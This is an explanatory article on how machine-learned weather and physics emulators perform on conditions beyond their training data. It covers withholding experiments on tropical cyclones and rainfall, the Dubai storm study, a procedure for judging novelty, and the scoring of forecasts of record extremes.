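# Machine-learned weather models and physics emulators outside their training data

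## What learned emulators are and what lies outside their training data

A learned emulator, which engineers also call a neural surrogate, is a neural network trained to reproduce the behaviour of a physical system or of a computer simulation of one. Learned emulators forecast the weather, approximate climate models and replace computationally demanding simulations of fluids and materials. The alternative is a physics-based model, which forecasts by numerically solving equations of motion, energy and moisture. Since 2022, weather emulators have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on most standard scores while using far less computing power, and several weather services now run them every day.

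Learned emulators get all their skill from past data, but users often need a forecast most when conditions differ from the past, such as in a heatwave hotter than any on record or a warmer climate. Extrapolation means predicting correctly in conditions that are more extreme than any in the training data, or different in kind. How well learned emulators extrapolate is disputed, and the dispute depends on details of how each kind of forecast is produced.

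### Forecasting from equations

A physics-based weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft do not measure every variable everywhere, so forecasters combine their observations with a short forecast started earlier, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) outlines. The resulting global map of wind, temperature, pressure and moisture is called an analysis. A program then calculates how each grid cell will change over the next few minutes, based on its neighbours and the laws of motion and heat, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. Specialists tune approximate formulas, called parametrisations, to represent processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual thunderstorms.

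Researchers usually compare learned weather models with forecasts from the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), often HRES or the IFS ensemble. HRES was a single high-resolution forecast, with one predicted value per place and time, on a grid of 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude. A ten-day run took around an hour on a supercomputer. The IFS ensemble is a set of about 50 forecasts started from slightly different states, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the outcome is. On 12 May 2026, an upgrade removed the duplication between HRES and the ensemble's control forecast, the member with an unaltered starting state (ECMWF, 2026), but most published comparisons still use HRES.

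ECMWF also used the IFS to build ERA5, its reconstruction of past global weather. For every hour of the past several decades, ERA5 combines observations from that time with a short forecast from a single version of the IFS, the one in operation in 2016. This gives a complete and consistent record on a 0.25-degree grid. Learned weather models are usually trained on ERA5, so they learn from the output of a physics-based model as well as from measurements. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, and expects to publish the first years of it towards the end of 2027.

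### Forecasting from past weather

A learned model replaces the equations with a single fitted function that maps the current weather to the weather some hours later. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes two global states, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and outputs the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points, some 236 million values in all. Feeding the output back in gives the state at twelve hours, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. This procedure, called a rollout, takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

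Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters until its predictions are close to the ERA5 values for the same time. Lam and colleagues used data from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. They first scored single-step predictions, then gradually extended the training rollouts to twelve steps, or three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips.

"Close" here means a small squared error, and that choice has consequences for extremes. For a given starting state, let Y be the outcome and c the forecast. The expected squared error is then

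E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)².

The forecast does not affect the first term, and the second is zero when c equals the conditional mean E[Y], the average of all outcomes possible given the starting state. Suppose a storm has an even chance of striking a town with winds of 30 metres per second or missing it and leaving winds of 10. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20, which occurs in neither case. On a map, the same averaging turns a storm of uncertain position into a broad, weak one. This loss of fine detail and peak values is called blurring, and it grows with lead time because uncertainty does. A model trained on squared error therefore tends to undershoot a rare peak even when its training data contain many like it, so a forecast can fall short of an extreme for reasons unrelated to extrapolation.

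Ensemble forecasts avoid the averaging by producing many distinct outcomes. Some learned ensembles use diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into a plausible next state through repeated small corrections. Others are trained directly on a proper score, which a forecaster optimises on average only by stating the true probabilities. These need one run of the network per forecast step, while diffusion models need many. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* gives this as a reason for adopting the score-based approach.

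Six names come up repeatedly in the tests:

- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, gives single forecasts.
- Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, gives single forecasts.
- FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives single forecasts.
- FourCastNet, from Nvidia, gave single forecasts in its original form; FourCastNet 3 trains on a probabilistic score and gives ensembles.
- GenCast, from Google DeepMind, gives ensembles by diffusion, in steps of 12 hours.
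- WeatherNext 2, Google's newer system, gives ensembles and builds on a network design that trains on a probabilistic score.

### The results that earned trust

GraphCast's reputation comes from a comparison with HRES over 2018, a year its developers had kept out of training. Lam and colleagues compared the two models' errors on 1,380 targets, covering 69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 lead times from twelve hours to ten days. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, which was given little weight in training. When the two highest levels were excluded, its share of statistically significant wins rose to 99.7%.

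Smoothing accounts for little of GraphCast's lead over HRES. Squared error rewards smooth forecasts and HRES did not smooth, so Lam and colleagues fitted the best possible blurring filter to each model and compared them again. GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of targets. GenCast, which produces ensembles rather than single forecasts, beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

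Both tallies average over the globe and every day in the test period. Unprecedented days are by definition a tiny part of such an average, so a model could fail on all of them without losing on any target. Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models have so far remained better at forecasting record-breaking events, but describe the evidence on those events as narrower.

Weather centres have moved from testing such models to relying on them. ECMWF runs its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) both as a single forecast and as an ensemble. AIFS Single, which ECMWF trained to minimise squared error, became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble followed that summer, and ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 in May 2026. The current ensemble has 51 members and produces 15-day forecasts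 four times a day, according to *AIFS ENS v2* (2026).

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three systems in December 2025: a single forecast called AIGFS, a 31-member ensemble called AIGEFS, and a hybrid. NCEP, NOAA's forecasting arm, adapted AIGEFS from GraphCast. The hybrid combines AIGEFS with NOAA's physics-based ensemble, for 62 members in all, and outperformed both in early tests, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). A July 2026 upgrade to AIGFS changed its training objective, which had been the squared error at individual grid points. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) attributes less blurring and better forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity to this change and further training.

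By May 2026, Germany and Canada were producing real-time forecasts with their own learned models, AICON and GEML. Britain's FastNet was still in development that summer, according to Meteorological Technology International. ECMWF stopped its real-time runs of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora in May 2026. Most published tests therefore mainly cover models that are not now in service, and their results may not carry over to the models that succeeded them.

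### Why a good fit implies nothing outside the data

If a function f fits every training example, so does f + h, where h is any function that is zero throughout the range of the training data and takes arbitrary values outside it. Error on the training data, or on held-out data from the same range, can't distinguish f from f + h, even though the two may differ by any amount outside that range.

Many functions can fit the same training data, and a network's design and training determine which one it learns. A network built from rectified linear units, a common component that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, continues in a straight line once the input is far enough from the data, though nothing about the atmosphere makes a straight line correct. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) attributes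 this problem to the same flexibility that makes neural networks good at interpolation. The networks have almost no built-in assumptions about the process behind the data, so their behaviour is arbitrary where data are missing. Any guarantee about their behaviour there requires an added assumption about how the relation between inputs and outputs continues beyond the data.

A pendulum makes this concrete. Take a weight on a rigid rod of length L, without friction. If it swings out to an angle θ on each side, its period is

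T(θ) = T₀ / AGM(1, cos(θ/2)), with T₀ = 2π√(L/g).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and T₀ is the period of a very small swing. AGM is the arithmetic-geometric mean, found by repeatedly replacing the two numbers with their average and the square root of their product until they agree. At 20 degrees the formula gives a period 0.8% longer than T₀. A network trained on swings of up to 20 degrees can therefore learn that the period is constant and be wrong by less than 1% on every example. The table shows how that rule performs on wider swings, next to a more refined rule, T = T₀(1 + θ²/16) with θ in radians.

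| Widest angle | True period, relative to T₀ | Constant rule | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | +0.8% | 0% | +0.8% |
| 90° | +18% | 0% | +15% |
| 150° | +76% | 0% | +43% |

Within the training range, the refined rule is accurate to better than one part in ten thousand, and no realistic test on small swings would detect its error. At 150 degrees, the period it predicts is still 19% too short. Improving the rule's accuracy inside the range also improved it somewhat outside, but we couldn't tell by how much from small swings alone.

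Someone who knows the equation of motion, θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, can measure g/L from small swings and then calculate the period at any angle. The sine comes from mechanics rather than from the data. Using the equation is also an assumption, and it can fail. If a string replaces the rod, it goes slack on swings wider than 90 degrees and the equation no longer applies. Physics-based weather models are in a similar position. Their equations of motion hold in a record heatwave as they do on a mild day, but their parametrisations are approximations tuned on familiar weather. Messori and colleagues list parametrised convection, finite resolution and systematic biases among these models' limits.

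Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare large values, shows how much a weaker assumption can buy. It concerns the tail of a distribution, the part above some high threshold u. Under mild conditions, the chance that a value exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds it at all, is approximately

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape γ determines whether the tail has a finite upper limit (negative γ), declines exponentially (zero), or is heavy, so that enormous values remain possible (positive γ). An analyst estimates both from the moderately large values in the record, then uses them to calculate the probability of values larger than any observed.

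The extrapolated temperatures depend strongly on the shape parameter γ. Consider a station where 1% of days exceed u and σ is 2 °C. The temperature exceeded on one day in 10,000 is 6.0 °C above u if γ is −0.2, 9.2 °C above it if γ is 0, and 15.1 °C above it if γ is 0.2. The assumption narrows the possible continuations to one family of curves, but choosing a curve from that family still depends on a small number of large values.

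The theory's formula also can't be used to predict from today's weather whether a temperature will occur next Tuesday, because it gives only how often that temperature will occur. Engelke and colleagues review extensions that do take predictors into account but require further assumptions. These extensions also treat the extreme case as a rare draw from the same distribution as the training data, which is no longer true when the climate changes.

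### Five ways of leaving the training data

"Outside the training data" covers several different situations. They call for different tests, and a single forecast can involve more than one of them.

The simplest way for a case to fall outside the training data is to have a larger amplitude, as with the pendulum at 150 degrees. In weather, this means a temperature, wind speed or rainfall total beyond anything in the training period. The standard example is the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, which broke national records by several degrees. Whether a value is new to a global model depends on where one looks for precedents, since a value never seen in one place may be ordinary in another.

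Familiar values can also occur in a new combination. A pendulum that swings to 20 degrees passes through every angle up to 20, but it reaches its top speed at the bottom and never has that speed at 20 degrees. A push that gives it both at once sends it out to 28 degrees, although each value was within the range of the data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found something similar when they removed all major tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. The remaining data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, where pressure and wind are less tightly linked. Despite these examples, the network forecast that Hurricane Lee, which reached the highest category in 2023, would weaken. Checking each variable's range separately would not have detected the problem.

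Changing the boundary conditions or parameters alters the rule that connects one state to the next. If the pendulum's rod is longer, the same angle and speed lead to a different next state. An emulator can respond to such a change only if the changed quantity is among its inputs and varied during training. ECMWF's published list of inputs for AIFS ENS v2 includes terrain, the land-sea mask, incoming sunlight and the time of day and year, but not carbon dioxide concentration. Additional carbon dioxide can therefore affect the model's forecasts only through the temperatures, humidity and other fields in the starting state.

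Slow drift of this kind may already affect forecasts slightly. Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast, on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and tested them all on 2021. Training through 2020 improved the scores, and they speculate that the newer data captured recent trends. The later versions also had more training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of drift.

A longer rollout can take a model out of its training data even when the starting state is ordinary. For the pendulum at 20 degrees, an error of 0.8% in the period makes little difference over one swing, but after about 65 swings the forecast has the weight on the wrong side. After the first step, a network also takes its own outputs as inputs, and these grow smoother than any state in ERA5. GraphCast was trained on rollouts of 12 six-hour steps. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and a century would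 take about 146,000.

One way to limit the build-up of errors is to take fewer steps. ECMWF lengthened the step from 6 hours to 24 for this reason in its experimental six-week forecasts, announced on 4 December 2026 (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). A six-week forecast therefore takes 42 steps instead of 168.

The least obvious way to leave the training data is to start a model from states estimated by a different system, even when the weather is the same. Every upgrade of the IFS changes the analysis slightly, which changes the input to learned models that start from it. For example, soil moisture shifted with a new IFS version, and AIFS Single 1.0 then produced blobs of unphysical rain, according to slides from GEWEX (2026), an international research programme on water and energy. ECMWF released version 1.1 in August 2025 to correct a fault in the precipitation forecasts.

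The upgrade of May 2026 allowed a cleaner test. Beforehand, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry ran the same learned models for two months from both the old analysis and the new one (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026). The new analysis improved the IFS's own forecasts, barely changed those of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, and worsened those of GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1. The three that got worse were the only ones that had been fine-tuned, meaning that they had a short second round of training on ECMWF's operational analyses after the main round on ERA5. Fine-tuning usually improves forecasts because it fits the model to the states it will start from, but it also ties the model more closely to the quirks of one version of the analysis. Five models are too few to rule out other explanations. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in near-surface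 temperature rose by up to 20% for AIFS version 1.

ECMWF responded by adding five months of prototype data from the new system to the fine-tuning of version 2, which removed most of the damage. But *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still reports near-surface temperature errors in the Arctic 30% larger than those of the previous version running from the old analysis. The researchers scored each version against the analysis it started from, so the two versions had different references, and the increase was less evident against direct observations. Clare and colleagues suspect the cause is a gap in the new training data, which covered mid-May to September 2024 plus December and so contained little winter sea ice.

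## Finding out whether an event is new to the model

A good forecast of a record storm is evidence of extrapolation only if the training data held nothing comparable. That is hard to establish for a model trained on decades of global weather, so some researchers remove a class of events from the training data, retrain the network from random weights, and test it on the removed events. They compare it with a copy trained on the full data, which shows how well the same design performs when the training data include such events. These experiments take a lot of computing because researchers can't reuse an existing model, whose weights already reflect the removed events.

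### A missing wing of the Lorenz system

Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, ran an early test of this kind on a system small enough to draw. Edward Lorenz's model of 1963, a much simplified picture of convection, has three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

With the usual constants (σ = 10, ρ = 28, β = 8/3), the state circles one of two points and switches between them at irregular intervals. Plotted in three dimensions, its path looks like the two wings of a butterfly. The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so the two wings are symmetric. A network that had learned the equations from one wing could forecast in both.

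The network took the three variables as input and predicted their values 0.01 time units later. When Scher and Messori trained it on both wings, its typical error was below 0.03, and running it on its own output for a million steps produced a realistic butterfly. They then trained it on one wing only. Its error in the other wing rose to about 0.7, which made the forecasts there useless, and paths that started there went straight back to the wing used in training.

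The results depended on how much of the training data Scher and Messori removed. When only the tip of one wing was missing, errors there were about ten times those elsewhere, but the forecasts remained somewhat reasonable and long runs still reproduced the whole butterfly. Scher and Messori could not say how large a gap has to be before a network fails.

They found a reason for the failure. In a network trained on both wings, they froze the 20 units in each layer whose output varied least within the left wing, holding each at its average value. Forecasts in the left wing hardly changed, but those in part of the right wing became much worse. The network had learned separate rules for separate regions, and the training data for one region had not shaped the rule for the other.

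A larger system gave the opposite result. Lorenz's 1995 model has a ring of grid points, here 40, each influenced by its neighbours. Scher and Messori removed all states with certain combinations of wave strengths from the training data, and the network's errors on those states were no larger than on the rest. They found this counter-intuitive, since the larger system seems harder. The likely explanation is that the network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small rule at every point, using only a few neighbouring values. A pattern that is new for the ring as a whole can consist of short stretches that occurred many times in training.

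Scher and Messori also withheld values of a constant. They supplied σ as an extra input and let it rise slowly during training, for example from 10 to 11. Outside that range, the network's forecasts were worse than those of a network that did not receive σ. Wider ranges helped, most clearly in the 1995 system, where networks trained on a broad enough range of the forcing could partly generalize its effect to new values. Supplying a quantity as an input therefore helps little if it barely varied in the training data.

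Removing a whole wing from the training data is a severe test. Scher and Messori compare it to asking a network to simulate winter after training on the other seasons, whereas rare extremes are scattered along the sparse edges of the data. A weather model may behave more like the network trained without a wing or the one trained without a tip, depending on the model and the event, so it needs to be tested on real weather.

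### Tropical cyclones without the strong ones

The most thorough test of that kind is *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. Sun and colleagues used the original FourCastNet, which predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps, because its code was public and it took much less computing to train than newer models. Each network still took about a week to train on four graphics processors, and they trained 25.

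They sorted the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 by the lowest sea-level pressure anywhere between 30°S and 30°N. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. They made five training sets from the sorted data.

| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) |
| Rand | An equal number of samples at random, none of them with pressure below 988 hPa |
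| noWP | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa limit is close to the median ERA5 pressure for a Category 3 storm, the middle of the five-step hurricane scale. The noTC set therefore contained tropical cyclones of roughly Category 1 and 2 but no major ones. Sun and colleagues also removed the two samples before each strong storm, because the last stage of training compares forecasts with the data two steps ahead and would have used the storm as a target. These removals took out a quarter of the data. The Rand set lost the same amount and kept the same balance of seasons, so a difference between the two can't come from the amount of data.

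Five networks were trained on each training set, starting from different random weights. They were tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, the study's criterion for Category 5. ERA5 understates the strength of storms, so this criterion applies only within ERA5, and more than 20 real storms reached Category 5 in those years. Each forecast started from one of 51 states, either the ERA5 state or one of 50 slightly altered versions of it. Each training set therefore had 255 forecasts per storm, or 5,100 over all 20 storms.

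When the forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the noTC networks correctly predicted its deepening for about a day. Near 988 hPa the predicted deepening slowed abruptly, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after the crossing, from a state already outside the training range, the networks predicted that the storm would weaken. The Lorenz network made a similar error when its predictions returned to the wing covered by its training data.

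Hurricane Lee shows the size of the error. Sun and colleagues report that its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, and that nearly all the forecasts from the Full and Rand networks went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Over all 20 storms, a few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable and were about to break down.

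The Full and Rand networks performed about equally well, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause. Both still made the storms somewhat too weak.

The usual checks would not have revealed the noTC networks' weakness. Their errors over the globe and the tropics matched those of the Full networks, as did their forecasts of Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. The ensemble's spread would not have alerted a forecaster to Lee either, because the forecasts from five separately trained networks and 51 starting states all underestimated the danger.

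The equally deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in the noTC data, did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different way those storms work. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses. A network receives the whole state of the atmosphere, so the same pressure is part of a different pattern, often with light winds. They inferred this explanation from the joint statistics of wind and pressure, and the experiment did not test it separately. An unphysical imbalance between wind and pressure in the forecast storms can't account for the difference, because it was about as large in the Full networks.

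Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. The noWP networks had no major cyclones from the Western Pacific in their training data, but they forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. In 3 of the 13 Western Pacific cases they did about as well as the Full networks. The noNA networks also forecast that every test storm in the North Atlantic would intensify. The networks could instead have learned a separate rule for each ocean, because their inputs implicitly reveal location. The remaining shortfall may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from. The Western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the samples missing from noTC, and the North Atlantic for about 9%.

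The experiment is convincing evidence that FourCastNet has trouble with large jumps in intensity. It is weaker evidence about small jumps, because the noTC networks had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, and they did go several hectopascals past their training limit. Sun and colleagues expect the same weakness in other learned models, reasoning that all of them fit a step from one state to the next without any physics. They present this as a conjecture, and say that other kinds of extremes may be learnable from weaker examples.

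### Rain in Dubai and its precedents elsewhere

GraphCast costs far more to train than FourCastNet, so most research groups cannot afford a full withholding experiment with it. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with an event that GraphCast forecast well and looks for what in the model's training could explain the success. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) lists the study as in press at *Science Advances* under a new title, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

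In ERA5, the rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 reached an average of 60 mm in 12 hours over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The highest value for that box between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm, in the right place and within 6 to 12 hours of the right time. GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi placed the storm correctly but forecast only about 25 mm, less than the 1979–2021 maximum.

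In some places, gauges recorded far more rain than ERA5 shows. In *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport. The Dubai study still treats ERA5 as the truth because the models learned their rainfall from it, and because a gauge reading at one point isn't comparable with an average over a large grid box.

The storm was also unusually predictable. Magnusson and colleagues found that, from ten days ahead, the mean of the IFS ensemble equalled or exceeded the highest value in ECMWF's past forecasts for that place and season. In the last days before the storm, it was about four times that value. AIFS picked up the signal one to two days later than the ensemble. The Dubai case is therefore evidence that learned models can forecast a value far above the local record, but there is no sign that they did so better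 than a physics-based model.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways in which GraphCast could have forecast the Dubai storm. One is extrapolation, in which the network learned from weaker rain near Dubai how a stronger storm there would behave. The other is what they call translocation, in which the network learned from similar events elsewhere in the world to forecast one that was unprecedented locally. Of the two, only extrapolation would work for a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979, because translocation requires at least one region to have already had a similar storm.

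Translocation is possible only if the training data contain suitable storms. The Dubai rain came from a mid-latitude type of low-pressure system that had drifted unusually far south, so Sun and colleagues used a tracking program to search ERA5 for similar systems between 20°N and 50°N. They kept storms from November to April with more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, and discarded any near a known tropical cyclone. Many of the remaining storms had at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, and the wettest had 126 mm.

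They then checked what had been unusual about the weather over Dubai. The northward wind about 1.5 kilometres up and the humidity were both near the top of their local ranges, but each had precedents. They had never been so high there together, and their product, which determines how much moisture the wind carries, was well beyond anything in the local training data. However, a joint histogram of wind and humidity for similar storms across the whole latitude band does include combinations like Dubai's.

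These comparisons establish that GraphCast had an opportunity to learn from other regions. To see whether it could draw on distant information, Sun and colleagues computed its effective receptive field, the part of the input that influences a given output. Let P be the rainfall forecast at the wettest grid point near Dubai six hours ahead, and let X(s) be an input variable at location s. The effective receptive field is a map of the derivative

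∂P/∂X(s),

which the software obtains by working backwards through the network from the output to the input. A large value at s means that a small change there would noticeably alter the forecast for Dubai. GraphCast relied mainly on nearby points, but its map also had weaker sensitivities all over the globe. For AIFS they filled a band of latitudes.

This is the weakest part of the case. The map shows which places influence one forecast, but not which past storms shaped the weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that wide sensitivity does not guarantee translocation. Translocation may not require wide sensitivity either. GraphCast uses the same weights in every region, so a rule fitted to storms over Florida also applies over Dubai, even if the network uses only nearby points. The convolutional network on the Lorenz ring could transfer patterns the same way.

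In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the trained GraphCast on data for 2008 to 2017 in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai region at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. They reasoned that if the network had learned its Dubai forecast from local rain, the cap should make no difference. Its five-day forecast for Dubai fell from more than 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. The forecast winds and pressures of the storm stayed accurate, the global scores over 72 test dates in 2024 hardly changed, and tropical rainfall, which they had not capped, remained largely the same.

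The result is strong evidence that GraphCast applies what it learned about rain elsewhere to Dubai. But capping the rainfall left violent storms in the training data as false examples, with their original winds and moisture but only moderate rain. Even a network able to extrapolate from weak storms would learn from these examples that rainfall levels off at 30 mm. The experiment therefore doesn't show what GraphCast would have forecast if storms that wet had been absent from the data. Sun and colleagues also compared the altered network with the original, not with a copy fine-tuned in the same way on uncapped data, although the stable global scores make general damage an unlikely explanation. They did not repeat the test on AIFS, so translocation remains an inference for that model.

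GraphCast did worse on storms that were not new to it. Sun and colleagues tested it on the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, below the training data's maximum of 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, it forecast about 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5.

Rarity is one possible cause, since a few storms have little effect on an average over all training examples. Blurring is another, and FuXi's forecasts for Dubai help separate the two. One day ahead, FuXi predicted 44 mm, well above the local maximum of 33 mm. The event was as new to FuXi one day ahead as it was five days ahead, so novelty can't explain most of the shortfall in the five-day forecast. FuXi also lost fine detail much faster than GraphCast as lead time increased. FuXi's developers had tuned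 it for low errors over long forecasts, which rewards smooth fields.

Sun and colleagues found no sign that GraphCast extrapolates beyond its training data, but they do not rule it out. Blurring on this scale could hide a modest ability to do so.

### Withholding tests on other models and events

Few researchers have repeated the full procedure on other models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) recommends it as a way to measure how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in the training data. The work published in 2026 covers rainfall and tropical cyclones, and most of it tests something easier than forecasting an event of unprecedented strength.

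*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that looks most favourable to extrapolation. It presents StormGen, a diffusion model that generates many possible continuations of a rainstorm from its first hours. The researchers trained StormGen on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas after removing the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations of each withheld storm from its opening rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. That share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe, which is the opposite of what happened with FourCastNet.

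But Tsao and colleagues instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data, while a forecast model has to predict from the starting state alone that a storm will become extreme. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, and this bias alone would put some of them in the withheld range. Given a single hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median of 268 mm for the next 24 hours over two Houston watersheds, against 168 mm in the reference data. The experiment shows that a network can generate storms beyond its training range when told to, but not that it can predict when one will occur.

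A test closer to Sun and colleagues' design is under way in Belgium. *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* (Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a learned model of Western Europe, one trained on a complete climate simulation and the other on the same simulation with its heaviest rainfall masked. The researchers compare the two by return levels, the amounts that rainfall exceeds on average once in a given number of years. Because the reference is a physics-based simulation with a 4-kilometre grid, they know how often the masked events occur in it. The abstract, updated in June 2026, gives no results.

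Two studies of tropical cyclones withheld regions from training instead of intensities. *FAST-ML* (2026) describes a hybrid model of storm intensity, with learned components inside physical equations. The model kept its skill in the Eastern Pacific after training only on North Atlantic storms. *3DTCR* (2026) presents a network that adds fine structure to the storms in FuXi's forecasts. Trained on the western North Pacific, the network also sharpened one storm in the eastern Pacific and one in the Atlantic. No detailed reference data existed to check this result, and the study treats it as qualitative. Both studies are consistent with the finding that what a model learns from one ocean can apply to another. Neither provides evidence about storms stronger than any in the training data.

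### A procedure for judging novelty

Someone assessing a forecast usually can't retrain the model but can search its training data. The experiments on cyclones and rainfall suggest what to look for.

1. **Use the model's own data.** List the years and datasets behind the model, including any used for fine-tuning, and measure the event in the same units and on the same grid. The airport's 144 mm can't be set against ERA5's 33 mm, because they cover different areas and different lengths of time.

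2. **Search the whole globe.** Local records are too common to be informative. In a steady climate, a new value is equally likely to take any rank among itself and n earlier ones, so its chance of being the highest or lowest is 2/(n + 1). For GraphCast's 236 million values and 57,000 training states, that gives an average of some 8,000 local records in every new state, even in quiet weather. Many models also scale each variable by its global average and spread, not by local ones.

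3. **Check the combinations that drive the event.** With so many variables, every state is new in some combination, and a search through all of them would flag everything. Physical knowledge has to narrow the choice. For heavy rain, wind and humidity together are a sensible pair, and for cyclones, pressure and wind. A joint histogram shows whether the event lies among earlier cases or in an empty corner.

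4. **Count only events of the same kind.** Low pressure in a winter storm is no precedent for a tropical cyclone. Deciding which events are similar enough takes judgement, and the count depends on the definition, so it is worth trying a stricter and a looser one. If the precedents disappear under the stricter definition, the safer course is to treat the event as new.

5. **Measure the gap and the number of precedents.** A value slightly above the strongest comparable event is a smaller step than the one from Category 2 to Category 5. Several strong precedents in other regions are better than one, although no study has yet established how many a model needs.

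6. **Test the model on the precedents.** Take the strongest comparable events from years outside the training data and look at the model's forecasts at the same lead time. If it predicts 60 mm where 90 fell, it will probably undershoot a new event as well, and the remedy for blurring is different from the remedy for missing examples. If it does well on them and there are no precedents for the event in question, its good record is no evidence about that event: the FourCastNet networks without strong storms in their training data also did well on everything they had examples of.

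## Scoring single forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Withholding experiments give clear answers, but each covers one model and one class of event. Another approach is to score existing models, unchanged, on record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) did this for all land outside Antarctica. It is the most systematic test of its kind, and much of the 2026 dispute over learned weather models is about how to interpret its results.

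### Collecting the records

Zhang and colleagues began with ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the models they tested. For every grid cell s and calendar month m, they found the highest value at any of four times of day (00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC):

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m from 1979 to 2017.

Here x is the temperature two metres above the ground or the wind speed at ten metres. For cold records, the study used the lowest temperature instead. It then selected every case at 00 or 12 UTC in 2018 and 2020 in which ERA5 went beyond r. The thresholds stayed fixed even after a new record, because a model learns nothing from events after its training ends.

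The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold records almost five to one, as expected in a warming climate.

Each of these records is one grid cell at one time, so there were far fewer separate events than records. At 60°N a cell measures about 28 by 14 kilometres. A heatwave there that broke the record once a day for five days, in every cell of an area 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres, would account for about 13,000 of the year's heat records, or 8%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between neighbouring cells and leave it to later work.

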